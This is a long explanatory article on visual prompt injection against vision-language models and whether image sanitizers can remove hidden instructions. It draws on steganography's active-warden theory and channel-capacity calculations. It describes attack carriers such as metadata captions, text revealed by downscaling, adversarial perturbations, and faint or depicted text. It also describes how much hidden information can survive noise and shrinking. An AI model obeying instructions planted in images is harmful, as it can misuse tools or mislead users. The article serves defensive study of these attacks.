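# Can input sanitizers reliably remove hidden instructions from images sent to AI models?

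## How an image can carry an instruction into an AI model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or a tool call, which is a command that other software carries out. People use VLMs to read receipts, explain charts and operate computers from screenshots. Many of the images come from sources the user doesn't control, such as web pages and e-mails. In visual prompt injection, someone other than the user places an instruction in an image so that the model will act on it. In an example from Scientific American, a user asks an AI agent to tidy an inbox, but a doctored desktop wallpaper causes the agent to open the web browser and download a file instead.

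One proposed defense is a sanitizer, which alters every incoming image before the model reads it, without first deciding whether the image is malicious. Simple sanitizers blur, recompress or shrink the image. The alteration is meant to destroy any hidden instruction while preserving what the user needs. Whether it can do both depends on what happens to the image between the upload and the answer.

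### From upload to answer

A user might send one of Anthropic's Claude models an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch (1075 × 1520 pixels) and ask about the total at the bottom.

An uploaded image is a file, usually a JPEG, PNG, WebP or GIF, that holds compressed pixel data and often other fields, such as the date, camera, location or a caption. The service decodes the pixel data into a grid of colored dots and does not pass most of the rest to the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude receives no metadata from an image and only the first frame of an animation. OpenAI also states that its models do not process file names or metadata.

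The service next resizes the image. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide, the standard tier uses the largest size that keeps the image's proportions, has no side longer than 1,568 pixels, and needs no more than 1,568 patches of 28 × 28 pixels. The scan is within the length limit but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1307 pixels, removing about a quarter of the pixels. It then adds a blank strip at the bottom to fill the last row of patches, for a total of 33 × 47 = 1,551. Each patch becomes one image token, the unit the model uses to process the picture.

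Other models would get different pixels from the same upload. Claude models from version 4.7 onward allow 4,784 patches and would leave the scan at full size. OpenAI's newer models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image becomes 1,024 patches. GPT-6 Astra shrinks a 2048 × 2048 image to 1600 × 1600 at the "high" detail setting but doesn't resize it at the default setting. Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4o first scale the shorter side down to 768 pixels and then count tiles of 512 × 512. For Gemini, Google's *Media resolution* guide lists a token budget instead, 1,120 per image at the "high" level. Anyone who builds a sanitizer has to know which of these rules will apply to its output, because resizing also changes the image, and the attacker may have planned for that.

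Commercial developers publish little about what follows inside the model. For open models, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual arrangement. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A second component, the projection module, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The user's question becomes vectors in the same space. The software joins the two sequences into one, and the language model generates its answer token by token:

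$$P(y \mid x_p, x_v) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_p, x_v)$$

Here $x_p$ is the text prompt, $x_v$ the image and $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer. Every token depends on both the prompt and the image. The formula doesn't mark the prompt as a command and the image as material to look at, so any difference in how the model treats them comes from its training.

The model's answer may be a sentence for the user or a tool call, which the surrounding software parses and executes. An injected instruction that triggers a tool call can delete files or send out private data. Triggering such a call is difficult for the attacker because, as Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repeat-After-Me*, the model has to produce the exact function name and arguments, and a single spelling error can make the call fail.

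### Why a model may act on words in a picture

Chen and colleagues define a setting in which the user's request and the developer's instructions are trusted and the image is untrusted data. A secure agent would carry out the user's task whatever the image contained. Models sometimes follow instructions in the image anyway, because they learned from examples to follow instructions and have no separate input for content they must never obey.

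*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less weight vision-language models give a written instruction when it arrives as an image instead of text. The researchers gave six models simple instructions, such as replying with a certain word or writing in a certain language. When the only instruction was in an image, the models followed it almost every time. The researchers then paired an instruction in the text with an incompatible one in the image, using 21 such pairs and 420 queries per model. Every model followed the text more often than the image, from twice as often (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 times as often (Kimi-K2.6).

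They attribute this preference for text to training, in which developers teach models to obey mainly through written instructions and present images mostly as things to describe. Two further results support this explanation. The preference was largely absent in models that had not yet had instruction training, and it weakened when the researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless instructions in image form. So the preference is a by-product of current training, and a developer who wants a model to follow instructions in images, such as a photographed to-do list, may well train it away. Even now, it gives little protection. Chen and colleagues got commercial frontier models to make malicious tool calls in at least 47% of cases, although the user had asked for something unrelated.

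### Four carriers

An instruction can travel with an image in four ways, which differ in who or what can notice the instruction and in whether it reaches the model. One possible observer is a text filter, a program that scans the model's input for suspicious wording. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), a study of data theft through image inputs, bases its threat model partly on the general point that the classifiers and filters in practical use work on text and do not examine the pixels of an accompanying image.

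| Carrier | Example | Hidden from | Reaches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the file around the pixels | A command in a photo's caption field | The user who looks at the picture | Only if other software copies it into the prompt |
| Content that appears after resizing | Words that emerge when the service shrinks a photo | The user and the text filter | Only if the service resizes as the attacker expected |
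| Faint perturbations | A stock chart with slight noise that tilts the answer toward buying | The user and the text filter | Yes, if the pixel changes survive decoding and resizing |
| Text or depicted meaning | A printed notice in a street scene | Nobody who looks closely, but the text filter misses it | Yes |

**Image metadata.** In OpenAI's and Anthropic's documented services, a caption stored in an image's metadata does not reach the model if the image is sent the normal way. It can still reach the model through other software. For example, an agent may open the file with a tool that lists its metadata, which adds the caption to the conversation as text, the form of instruction that models follow most readily. A text filter might catch it at that point.

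A related technique hides data in the pixels themselves, such as in the lowest bit of each color value. According to *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), such methods can hide hundreds of characters with no visible change. Unless the attacker has shaped the data to affect the vision encoder directly, a program has to extract the message and pass it to the model, so this kind of data is more like a caption field than writing in the picture.

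An instruction can be hidden so that it appears only after the image is resized, in the version the model receives but not the one the user sees. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that text invisible at full resolution can appear in the smaller copy sent to the model. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) achieves a similar effect by hiding text in busy textures, such as woven fabric and dense foliage, where it becomes easier to recover after downsampling. A scanner that inspects the original upload can also miss the text. The attack depends on the resizing, so an image built for a service that shrinks it may not work on one that accepts it at full size.

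**Faint perturbations.** A perturbation is a set of small pixel changes that steer the model without looking like text. Attackers usually compute it from the model's gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, applied such changes to a chart of a falling stock. The open model LLaVA gave a sober answer when shown the clean chart and asked how the drop might affect investors. When shown an altered copy that looked natural to people, it called the drop an opportunity to buy, and when shown another, it included a link the attacker had chosen. The answers stayed on topic, which makes the manipulation hard for the user to spot.

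How often this works depends heavily on the set-up. Yang and colleagues report that their perturbations made models carry out the attacker's task in 66% of attempts without access to the target's internals, but their attacker knows the user's question and the original image in advance. *VisInject* (2026) tested universal perturbations, which were far better at disrupting answers than at controlling them. They disrupted about 66% of answers by an automatic measure, but introduced the kind of content the attacker wanted in at most 1.4% on any test image.

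An image can carry an instruction as text or depicted meaning, which the model needs only its ordinary ability to read and recognize things to pick up. The instruction can be in plain view, as in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers text placed in physical surroundings and captured by a camera. It can also be nearly invisible. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested text written into photographs in a color close to the background's, and the best configuration succeeded in up to 64% of attempts. The tests used GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, with no user request that could compete with the hidden instruction.

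The instruction doesn't have to be in words. *VPA-Guard* (2026), which covers image-to-video models, catalogs attacks that convey harmful intent through emojis, icons or rough drawings. A sanitizer that removed only text would leave these in place.

### What counts as a sanitizer

Researchers use the word "sanitizer" loosely. The "visual sanitizer" in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) looks for anomalies, scans metadata and checks any text in the image, which makes it mostly a detector. A detector decides whether an image is an attack, then blocks it or lets it through. A sanitizer alters every image without making that decision, so it can't be tricked into leaving one unchanged. The drawback is that it also alters the harmless pictures that the great majority of users send.

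Defenses inside the model act later than a sanitizer, on the model's internal computations or its training. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lets the model answer first, then tests how strongly the answer depends on unusual patterns in the information the model extracted from the image. If the dependence is strong, or if the answer would be just as likely under an unrelated question, it removes those patterns and generates a new answer. On its development data, the test flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers. Someone who can only send images to a commercial model over the internet can use a sanitizer but not these defenses.

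The last defense limits what the model may do and leaves the image unchanged. Trail of Bits recommends that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. This safeguard still works when the model follows a hidden instruction, but it doesn't prevent the instruction from biasing an answer, such as one about stocks.

### Measuring success and cost

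The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 120 of 200 attack images work on an unprotected model and 30 still work behind a sanitizer, the ASR falls from 60% to 15%. Utility retention is the model's score on ordinary tasks with the defense on, as a share of its score without it. If the model answers 400 of 500 ordinary questions correctly without the sanitizer and 360 with it, utility retention is 360/400, or 90%.

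Neither number is enough to judge a sanitizer by itself. Replacing every image with a gray square would bring the attack success rate to zero, but it would also remove everything the user wanted the model to see. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combine the share of attacks stopped and the utility retained in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. In the example, it is 2 × 85 × 90 / (85 + 90), or about 87. If the gray square retained 20% of the utility because the model could guess some answers, its harmonic mean would be about 33.

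Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define success differently. In one of their tests, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues count any executable call to the targeted function, whatever its arguments. For their tool-call attacks, Nguyen and colleagues require the attacker's exact arguments, a stricter standard that yields lower rates for the same behavior.

A low ASR can also mislead. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten images has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The 15% also describes only the 200 images in the test, and someone who studies the sanitizer may find an image that passes it every time. A builder would like a ceiling that holds for every image, including those no one has thought of yet. Can a transformation applied to every image, without first checking for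 an attack, limit what an attacker can say through the image?

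## Deciding what the sanitizer must keep and what it may destroy

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, have studied a version of this question since the 1980s. They consider someone who controls a channel, cannot tell which messages have hidden content, and alters all of them. For some channels, this removes all the hidden content. It depends on knowing what the legitimate users need, so that everything else can be destroyed.

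### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the standard problem in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden. In Anderson and Petitcolas's summary (*On The Limits of Steganography*, 1998), the warden will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan in a harmless-looking message, called the cover. Simmons had in mind a real case in which the US and the USSR wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to make sure that the other's sensor sent nothing more.

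A passive warden only reads messages, while an active warden changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas give examples from twentieth-century postal censorship. Censors deleted the X's that lovers put in letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased, which suggests that the word "dead" had carried a hidden message.

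Desmedt (1988) introduced the term "active warden" in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* and showed how thorough one can be. In Desmedt's system, the sender proves that a message is genuine by choosing a number and then answering questions about it. A dishonest sender could hide information in that number, so the warden multiplies it by a random one and adjusts the sender's later answer to match. The receiver's check still works, but the number that arrives reveals nothing about the sender's choice. The warden needn't suspect anyone, because the sender never had a legitimate reason to control that number.

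In these terms, a detector is a passive warden and a sanitizer is an active one. The idea is still used for network traffic, where *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) warns of hidden channels that adapt automatically to get past new filters.

### How much damage users will accept

Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built an active warden for internet traffic. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* describes its target as minimal requisite fidelity, the degree of fidelity that satisfies legitimate users but destroys covert communication. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) presented the approach as an alternative to responding to attacks after detecting them, when substantial damage may already have occurred. The warden instead reduces every possible carrier to minimal requisite fidelity in advance.

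The two halves of the definition can conflict. Suppose users accept an image shrunk to as little as 40% of its original width, and a hidden message becomes unreadable at 60%. Any width from 40% to 60% then works. If the message stays readable down to 30%, shrinking can't remove it without making the image too small for users, so the builder needs another transformation or a task that can be done with a lower-quality image.

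The carrier determines whether a builder can know the right level in advance. Fisk and colleagues call network packets, the small units in which computers send data over the internet, structured carriers. A published protocol defines each field in the header, the control data at the front of the packet. Some fields must have a fixed value and the receiver ignores others, so a warden can overwrite them without harming anyone. This gives high assurance that the warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels. Random noise would work poorly here, because changing one bit in the destination address sends the packet to the wrong computer.

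Images are unstructured carriers. No specification lists which pixels are meaningless, so a warden can add noise but must judge how much by perception. Anderson and Petitcolas tested this with sound and found that the tolerable damage depended on both the content and the method. They deleted some samples of a recording and duplicated others, which confuses a program looking for a hidden mark at fixed positions. They could do this to one sample in 8,000 of a pure tone, or one in 500 of classical music, before they or their colleagues heard a difference. With better resampling and filtering, they reached one in 500 for the pure tone and one in 50 for speech.

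A sanitized image can usually look ugly as long as the model still answers correctly, because the model receives the sanitized copy and the user keeps the original. The builder can therefore measure fidelity by how well the model's answers hold up after sanitizing (utility retention) instead of asking people what looks acceptable. The test has to use the model that will read the images, because a picture that looks fine to a person may have lost detail that the model relies on.

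An image upload contains both kinds of carrier. The file format defines the fields around the pixels, so a builder can be nearly as strict with those fields as a network warden is with packet headers, but can't have the same certainty about the pixels.

### What a traffic normalizer does

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) works through the structured case rule by rule. It describes a traffic normalizer that rewrites packets before they reach an intrusion detection system, which monitors traffic for attacks. An attacker can evade such a system by sending packets that it and the destination computer interpret differently.

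In one of their examples, the attacker sends two versions of each letter in a four-letter word: *n* or *r*, *i* or *o*, *c* or *o*, *e* or *t*. That allows 16 readings, including "nice" and "root", the usual name of an administrator account. The monitor can't tell which reading the destination will assemble, because operating systems choose between conflicting versions differently. The normalizer keeps the version of each letter that arrived first, so the monitor and the destination both receive the same meaningless string, "noct". An image that shows different words at different sizes creates a similar ambiguity, because the person inspecting it and the model may read different words.

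Handley and colleagues found their rules by going through the packet header field by field. For each field, they considered the possible values, how an attacker could exploit them, what the normalizer could do about it, and how that would affect legitimate traffic. They identified 73 normalizations and implemented 54. The following three differ in their effect on legitimate traffic.

The internet protocol reserves one header bit and requires it to be zero. If an attacker sets it to one, some systems may discard the packet and others may accept it. The normalizer resets the bit to zero. Legitimate traffic loses no information, because the bit should already be zero.

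A packet can travel in several fragments, and an attacker can send two overlapping fragments that contain different data for the same part of the packet. The normalizer reassembles the packet and forwards a single version. This doesn't change the meaning of legitimate packets, but the normalizer has to store fragments until the rest arrive. An attacker can try to fill its memory with packets that never become complete, so the normalizer limits the memory it uses for fragments and discards the oldest first.

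Each packet has a hop limit, a counter that every router on the way reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter runs out. An attacker can set the counter so that a packet passes the monitor but never reaches its destination. The normalizer raises low counters enough for any route inside the site. Most traffic is unaffected, but the change breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets with deliberately low counters. It could also leave a misrouted packet circling forever. Handley and colleagues leave such trade-offs to each site.

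The checks ran fast enough for practical use. On a PC that cost less than $1,000, with all checks enabled, the normalizer processed a recording of ordinary traffic at 101,000 packets per second, or 397 megabits per second. The PC could copy the packets without examining them at about 727,000 per second. When the researchers duplicated every TCP packet to simulate an attack, the normalizer slowed to about 60,000 packets per second. These tests moved packets only within the computer's memory, so the speeds don't include the time needed to receive and send them. The researchers concluded that an optimized version could keep up with a link of 100 megabits per second in both directions. Xing, Kang and Chen later wrote in *NetWarden* that existing defenses against network covert channels all reduce performance.

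Handley and colleagues also ran each test output through the normalizer again to make sure that nothing changed the second time. A packet can pass this test because the rules give it a normal form, but a photograph has none. Blurring a photograph again blurs it further, and repeating the process never leaves only the content that matters.

They set the unused padding bytes in a header to zero although they knew of no attack that used them. They reasoned that taking away an attacker's freedom to set those bytes could prevent an attack they had overlooked. This principle suits images well, because the builder of a sanitizer can discard a feature that no user needs without first finding out how someone might abuse it.

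Their normalizer also couldn't resolve every ambiguity. In TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, a sender can mark a position in the data as urgent. If the text is "robot" and the mark points to the *b*, the receiving application may get either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Both readings are legitimate, so a normalizer that doesn't know the application can't choose between them. Similarly, a sanitizer that doesn't know the user's task can't tell whether a shop sign in a street photo is clutter or what the user asked about.

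### Messages the warden has to leave alone

Even when the task is known, the sanitizer may have to keep the attacker's message because the task depends on the content that carries it. *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* (Craver, 1998) describes a supraliminal channel, in which the warden can see the information but cannot change it without spoiling the object, because the information is part of the object's meaningful content. Craver combined such a channel with a hidden one so that prisoners could communicate secretly without having agreed on a key beforehand.

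The subject of a picture can serve as a supraliminal message. If Alice sends a photo of a sailing boat, Bob will still recognize a boat after the warden adds a lot of noise. Such channels usually carry little information, but Craver, Li and colleagues (2008) described a faster one in *A supraliminal channel in a videoconferencing application*. They replaced the background in Apple's iChat with a computer animation whose seemingly random behavior encoded an encrypted message. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, by Craver, Li and Yu, puts the rate at hundreds of bits per second, with the message encoded in details such as the positions of raindrops.

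Readable text in an image is a supraliminal channel whenever the user needs the model to read text. For example, a photographed receipt might show a total in digits 10 pixels high and, below it, a sentence addressed to the model in letters of the same height. Blurring, noise, compression and shrinking affect both lines, so a setting that leaves the total legible will generally leave the sentence legible too. If the attacker uses larger or darker type than the shop did, the total becomes unreadable first. The sanitizer could look for the sentence and erase it, but it might misjudge which text belongs on the receipt.

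The sanitizer can remove the same sentence when the task doesn't require reading it. For example, if the user only wants to know whether a photo shows a beach, the sanitizer can destroy all the lettering without losing anything the user needs.

### Where the prison analogy breaks down

In steganography, Alice and Bob can agree in advance on where to hide a message and on a code that corrects errors. An attacker who plants an instruction in an image can't arrange this with a public vision-language model, which responds to images as it learned to in training. This helps the defender, because the instruction must use something the model already recognizes, such as words and symbols, or perturbations that exploit its learned responses. The model usually can't use data hidden in the lowest bits of the pixels, though Bob could.

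A public receiver also lets the attacker practice, whereas Alice can't rehearse with the warden. An attacker who has copies of the sanitizer and the model can try thousands of images in private and send only one that works. If the model is commercial, the attacker can at least buy access and test images on it. Anderson and Petitcolas assume that the warden knows the prisoners' method and that only their key is secret. The builder of a sanitizer should likewise assume that the attacker knows how the sanitizer works.

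The other large difference is the need for secrecy. Alice fails if the warden notices a message, even if Bob could have read it. An attacker who targets a model needs secrecy only if a person will look at the image. An agent that works through hundreds of web pages overnight may have no human observer, so the instruction can be in large plain type. When a user sees the image, the attacker has to hide the instruction from a casual glance, which is much easier than hiding it from a warden who runs statistical tests. A failed attempt may also have no consequences for the attacker, while Alice is put in solitary confinement if she is caught.

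### Does the square-root law help?

In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) proved a result that seems to favor sanitizers. An earlier square-root law, by Ker, Filler and Fridrich, limits how much prisoners can hide from a passive warden, who only inspects the cover. Li and Craver consider an active warden, who damages the cover to destroy the message. If the prisoners share no secret key, the number of errors needed to ruin their message grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A longer cover therefore makes the message more fragile. If the number of errors needed equaled the square root, the warden would have to damage 1% of a cover of length 10,000, but only 0.1% of one of length 1,000,000. The law applies even to a single message of constant length, and even if the warden has to scatter the errors at random.

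The reason is that the message has to look innocent. Craver, Li and Yu had earlier studied a channel in which everything Alice sends must look like a series of fair coin flips. Suppose she wants to send a single yes or no, and Bob reads "yes" if more than half the flips are heads. If appearances didn't matter, she could send 10,000 heads, and the warden would have to change 5,000 of them to alter the answer. But nobody would take that for chance. In a believable series of $n$ flips, the number of heads differs from half by an average of only about

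$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\sqrt{n}$$

For 10,000 flips this is 40, so changing about 40 flips is typically enough to reverse the answer. For 1,000,000 flips it is 400. A warden who may change 1% of the flips can change 100 of the 10,000 and 10,000 of the 1,000,000, so the warden's advantage grows with the length of the series.

More elaborate codes don't help Alice, because an error-correcting code adds regularities that let the receiver repair damage but that the warden would notice. Craver and colleagues calculated that, in practical transmissions, the great majority of messages contain one or two bits that are enough to ruin them. A shared key solves this, because Alice can add error correction first and then encrypt the result so that it looks random again.

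The law is of little help to someone building an image sanitizer. The attacker and the model share no secret key, which meets one of its conditions. But the proof also depends on the message looking like innocent content, and an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed can ignore that and write a sentence in bold type. A model can often read a sentence with several damaged letters, whereas the cryptographic keys that Craver and colleagues had in mind become useless if a single bit is wrong.

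Li and Craver ask whether a supraliminal channel is physically possible, because even very robust channels become more vulnerable as the cover grows. But their doubt concerns prisoners who have no key and must keep up an innocent appearance. It is no reason to expect noise to erase a legible sentence from a receipt while leaving the total readable.

The law might become useful if the defender combined a sanitizer with a strict detector. An attacker who had to make every image look statistically ordinary would have to give up bold type and repetition, and mild noise might destroy what was left of the message. But the defender couldn't calculate how much noise would be enough, because the statistics of natural images, unlike those of fair coin flips, aren't known exactly. An upper limit that also covers conspicuous messages has to come from channel capacity, the most information that can reliably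 pass through the sanitizer.

### Two fidelity specifications

No protocol defines what matters in an image, so the builder has to write a specification for each job. It should state the result the user needs, the image features that result depends on, and how many additional errors the user will tolerate. The sanitizer may destroy any other features. The figures below are illustrative, and a builder would replace them with measurements on the actual model.

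Suppose a user wants to sort 800 holiday photographs into albums for beaches, mountains, cities, food and people. Large shapes and approximate colors are usually enough for this, so the sanitizer could shrink a phone photo of 4032 × 3024 pixels by a factor of 18 in each direction, to 224 × 168. Letters 90 pixels high on a distant sign would shrink to 5 pixels and be barely readable, if at all. Letters 900 pixels high on a banner would still be 50 pixels high, so the sanitizer should also cover any text it finds. Sorting doesn't require text, so the sanitizer can do this without checking whether the text is malicious. If it mistakes a fence for lettering and blurs it, the model can still recognize the beach. The user might accept 3 additional misfiled photos in 100, or 24 in the whole collection.

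The sanitizer can destroy much less when the model has to read totals from receipts. In an A4 scan at 130 dots per inch, digits 2 millimeters high are about 10 pixels high, and about 9 after Claude's standard tier has shrunk the page. If the model starts to misread digits less than 8 pixels high, the sanitizer can hardly reduce the resolution. It can remove color, logos and paper texture, and it could convert the page to black and white, but only with a threshold that preserves faded print.

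The tolerance for error is lower too. If the model reads a total of 48.20 as 43.20, the result is wrong, however similar the two numbers look. If the sanitizer made the model misread one receipt in 50, an office processing 2,000 receipts a month would get 40 more wrong totals.

| | Sorting holiday photographs | Reading totals from receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Result needed | One album name per photo | An amount and its currency |
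| Must keep | Large shapes and main colors | Digits, decimal marks, minus signs, currency signs, and the word "total" next to its amount |
| May destroy | All text, fine detail, exact colors, metadata | Color, logos, pictures, paper texture, anything outside the page, metadata |
| Additional errors accepted | 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| What could still carry an instruction | Large drawings and symbols | Any text as legible as the total |

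The photo sorter's sanitizer can destroy nearly all the written instructions an attacker might use, but the receipt reader's has to let through any that are as legible as the total. Cropping the receipt to the area around the total would remove some of these instructions, if the sanitizer finds the right area. A stricter design would extract the amount into a fixed field and never show the model the picture.

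A small change in the user's request can change what the sanitizer must keep. If the user wants the photos sorted by town, place names on signs become useful and the sanitizer can no longer cover all text. A general-purpose assistant has to handle requests that need the text and requests that don't, so a single setting for every image would have to preserve whatever the most demanding user might need. The service could instead choose the specification from the user's typed request, which the attacker doesn't control. It should not base the choice on the image, because an attacker could then make a holiday photo look like a receipt to keep the text legible. If the user asks the model to transcribe everything on the page, the specification has to preserve all legible text, including any the attacker added.

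## Calculating how much information can survive

A fidelity specification lists what a sanitizer may destroy, but not how much information an attacker can still send through what remains. Information theory provides a way to calculate that amount in bits, and for some sanitizers the result holds for every image anyone could upload.

### What later steps can't restore

Suppose an attacker picks one of eight messages at random and hides it in a picture. Someone trying to guess the message faces eight equally likely possibilities, which is 3 bits of uncertainty because 2³ = 8. If the sanitized picture narrows these to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the picture has revealed 2 bits. This reduction is called mutual information. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, write it as

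$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, called its entropy, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows $Y$.

In information theory, a sanitizer is a channel because it takes in one image and outputs an altered one. Its capacity is the most information, in bits, that anyone can send through it reliably. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) follows Claude Shannon, who founded the field, and treats capacity as a property of the channel itself. The limit therefore applies to every way of encoding a message, including those the defender has never seen.

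The defender also gets help from the data-processing inequality. Let $M$ be the attacker's message, $Y$ the sanitized image and $Z$ whatever the model does with it. If $Z$ depends on $M$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(M;Z) \le I(M;Y)$$

No later step can recover information that the sanitizer's output $Y$ has lost, however good the model is. The builder can therefore calculate how much information survives in $Y$ without knowing anything about the model.

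The condition is easy to break by accident. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested a procedure in which a model first names the region it needs and then receives that region cut from the original photo. This helps models with small details. But if an agent cuts the region from the unsanitized file, information bypasses the sanitizer and the inequality no longer limits how much reaches the model. The limit also applies to each image separately, so it is ten times higher for an attacker who can send ten images.

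### A game between the hider and the sanitizer

Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan worked out the capacity for hidden messages by modeling the problem as a game between a hider and an attacker. They had watermarking in mind, where the hider is an honest party who marks a picture with its owner's name and the attacker is a pirate trying to remove the mark. In visual prompt injection, the hider is the malicious party who plants the instruction, and the sanitizer takes the attacker's role by trying to remove it.

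Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, give the formula as

$$C = \max_{P_{U,X \mid S,K}} \; \min_{A_{Y \mid X}} \; \big( I(U;Y \mid K) - I(U;S \mid K) \big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $S$ | The original picture |
| $X$ | The picture with the message in it |
| $Y$ | The picture after the sanitizer |
| $K$ | Anything the hider and the reader share in advance, such as a key |
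| $U$ | The codeword, a pattern that stands for the message in this particular picture |
| $P_{U,X \mid S,K}$ | The hider's strategy, which may change the picture by $D_1$ on average |
| $A_{Y \mid X}$ | The sanitizer's strategy, which may change it by a further $D_2$ on average |

The first term, $I(U;Y \mid K)$, is how much the sanitized picture still reveals about the codeword. The second term is subtracted because a hider who wants to keep the changes small prepares several codewords for each message and uses the one that best suits the picture. If there are 2¹⁰ distinguishable codewords and each message needs 2³ of them so that one will fit, only 2⁷ messages are possible. The reader can recover 10 bits, but 3 of them are used to fit the picture, which leaves 7 for the message.

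The hider chooses a strategy to maximize the difference, and the sanitizer responds with one that minimizes it. With a public vision-language model, $K$ is empty because the attacker has no prior arrangement with the model.

In the formula the hider moves first, but in daily use the sanitizer does, because it stays the same while attackers study it. The builder should therefore drop the minimum and calculate the maximum for that one sanitizer, which can be higher than the value of the game but never lower. Liu and Li point out that with a fixed channel and no shared key, the game reduces to the older Gelfand-Pinsker problem.

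### Noise and shrinking in numbers

The calculation is simple when the sanitizer adds Gaussian noise, random changes that follow a bell curve. Both distortions are mean squares. If the hidden changes are typically 2 gray levels out of 256, then $D_1 = 4$, and if the noise is typically 10 gray levels, then $D_2 = 100$. Each pixel can carry

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D_1}{D_2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1.04) \approx 0.028 \text{ bits}$$

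A gray image of one million pixels can therefore still carry about 28,000 bits, or 3,500 characters at 8 bits each, even though the noise is five times as strong as the message. The original picture doesn't appear in the formula because a hider who knows the picture can choose codewords to suit it. According to Liu and Li, the capacity in the Gaussian case is the same whether or not the reader has the original.

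The message survives because the hider can spread each bit over many pixels. Suppose the reader has the original image, and the hider raises or lowers each pixel in a 25 × 25 block by 2 gray levels, following one pattern for "yes" and the opposite pattern for "no". When the reader adds up the 625 changes according to the pattern, the message contributes 1,250. The noise contributes only about 250, because random errors partly cancel. The reader will mistake a "yes" for a "no" less than once in a million blocks. This simple method hides 1,600 bits in the image, and better codes come closer to 28,000.

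Braci, Delpha and colleagues (2008), in *Informed stego-systems in active warden context*, modeled an active warden as Gaussian noise and compared three practical hiding schemes. Under strong noise, a scheme that spreads each bit over several samples carried more information than one that chose codewords more elaborately. Under weak noise, the order was reversed. An attacker who expects a harsh sanitizer would therefore choose the scheme that spreads each bit.

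The table gives the capacity for the same hidden changes of 2 gray levels and an image of 1000 × 1000 pixels.

| What the sanitizer does | Bits that can survive |
|---|---|
| Adds noise of 10 gray levels | About 28,000 |
| Adds noise of 20 | About 7,200 |
| Adds noise of 60 | About 800 |
| Adds noise of 100 | About 290 |
| Shrinks the image to 100 × 100, then adds noise of 10 | About 283 |
| Adds noise of 10, then shrinks the image to 100 × 100 | Up to about 11,600 |

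Noise alone must reach about 60 gray levels, nearly a quarter of the range from black to white, to reduce the hidden information below 800 bits, or 100 characters. Few users would accept an image that noisy. Shrinking the image removes more hidden information with less damage. Reducing each side to a tenth removes about as much as noise of 100 gray levels, and the user can still recognize a beach in a picture of 100 × 100 pixels with mild noise.

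Adding noise is much less effective before the sanitizer shrinks the image than after. Shrinking by averaging blocks of 10 × 10 pixels reduces noise already in the image from 10 gray levels to 1, while a hidden change that is the same across a whole block keeps its full strength.

### One image at a time

Moulin and O'Sullivan assume in their formula that the sequence is very long, that the sanitizer treats each symbol independently, and that the reader knows exactly what the sanitizer does. An attacker who sends one photograph to a model can't rely on any of these assumptions. Liu and Li drop all three and ask how often a hider fails when using the channel once.

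For a single known sanitizer and a hider who stays within $D_1$, their upper bound on the probability of failure is the average of

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + L \cdot 2^{-i}}$$

where $L$ is the number of possible messages. The quantity $i$ is the information that the sanitized picture happens to give about the codeword, minus the part spent on fitting the original. If $i$ exceeds $\log_2 L$ by 10 bits, the expression is about 0.1%. If it falls 5 bits short, the expression is 97%.

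In any one image, $i$ depends on how much the noise happens to corrupt the codeword. A standard approximation for Gaussian noise puts the variation at about 280 bits around 28,000, or 1%, in the megapixel image with noise of 10. In the thumbnail, it is about 28 bits around 283, or 10%. A hider who wants the thumbnail message to fail only once in 1,000 attempts must limit it to roughly 200 bits. A hider who needs only one success in ten attempts can try about 320 bits, which is more than the capacity. Capacity is therefore not a strict limit when the image is small and the attacker can retry.

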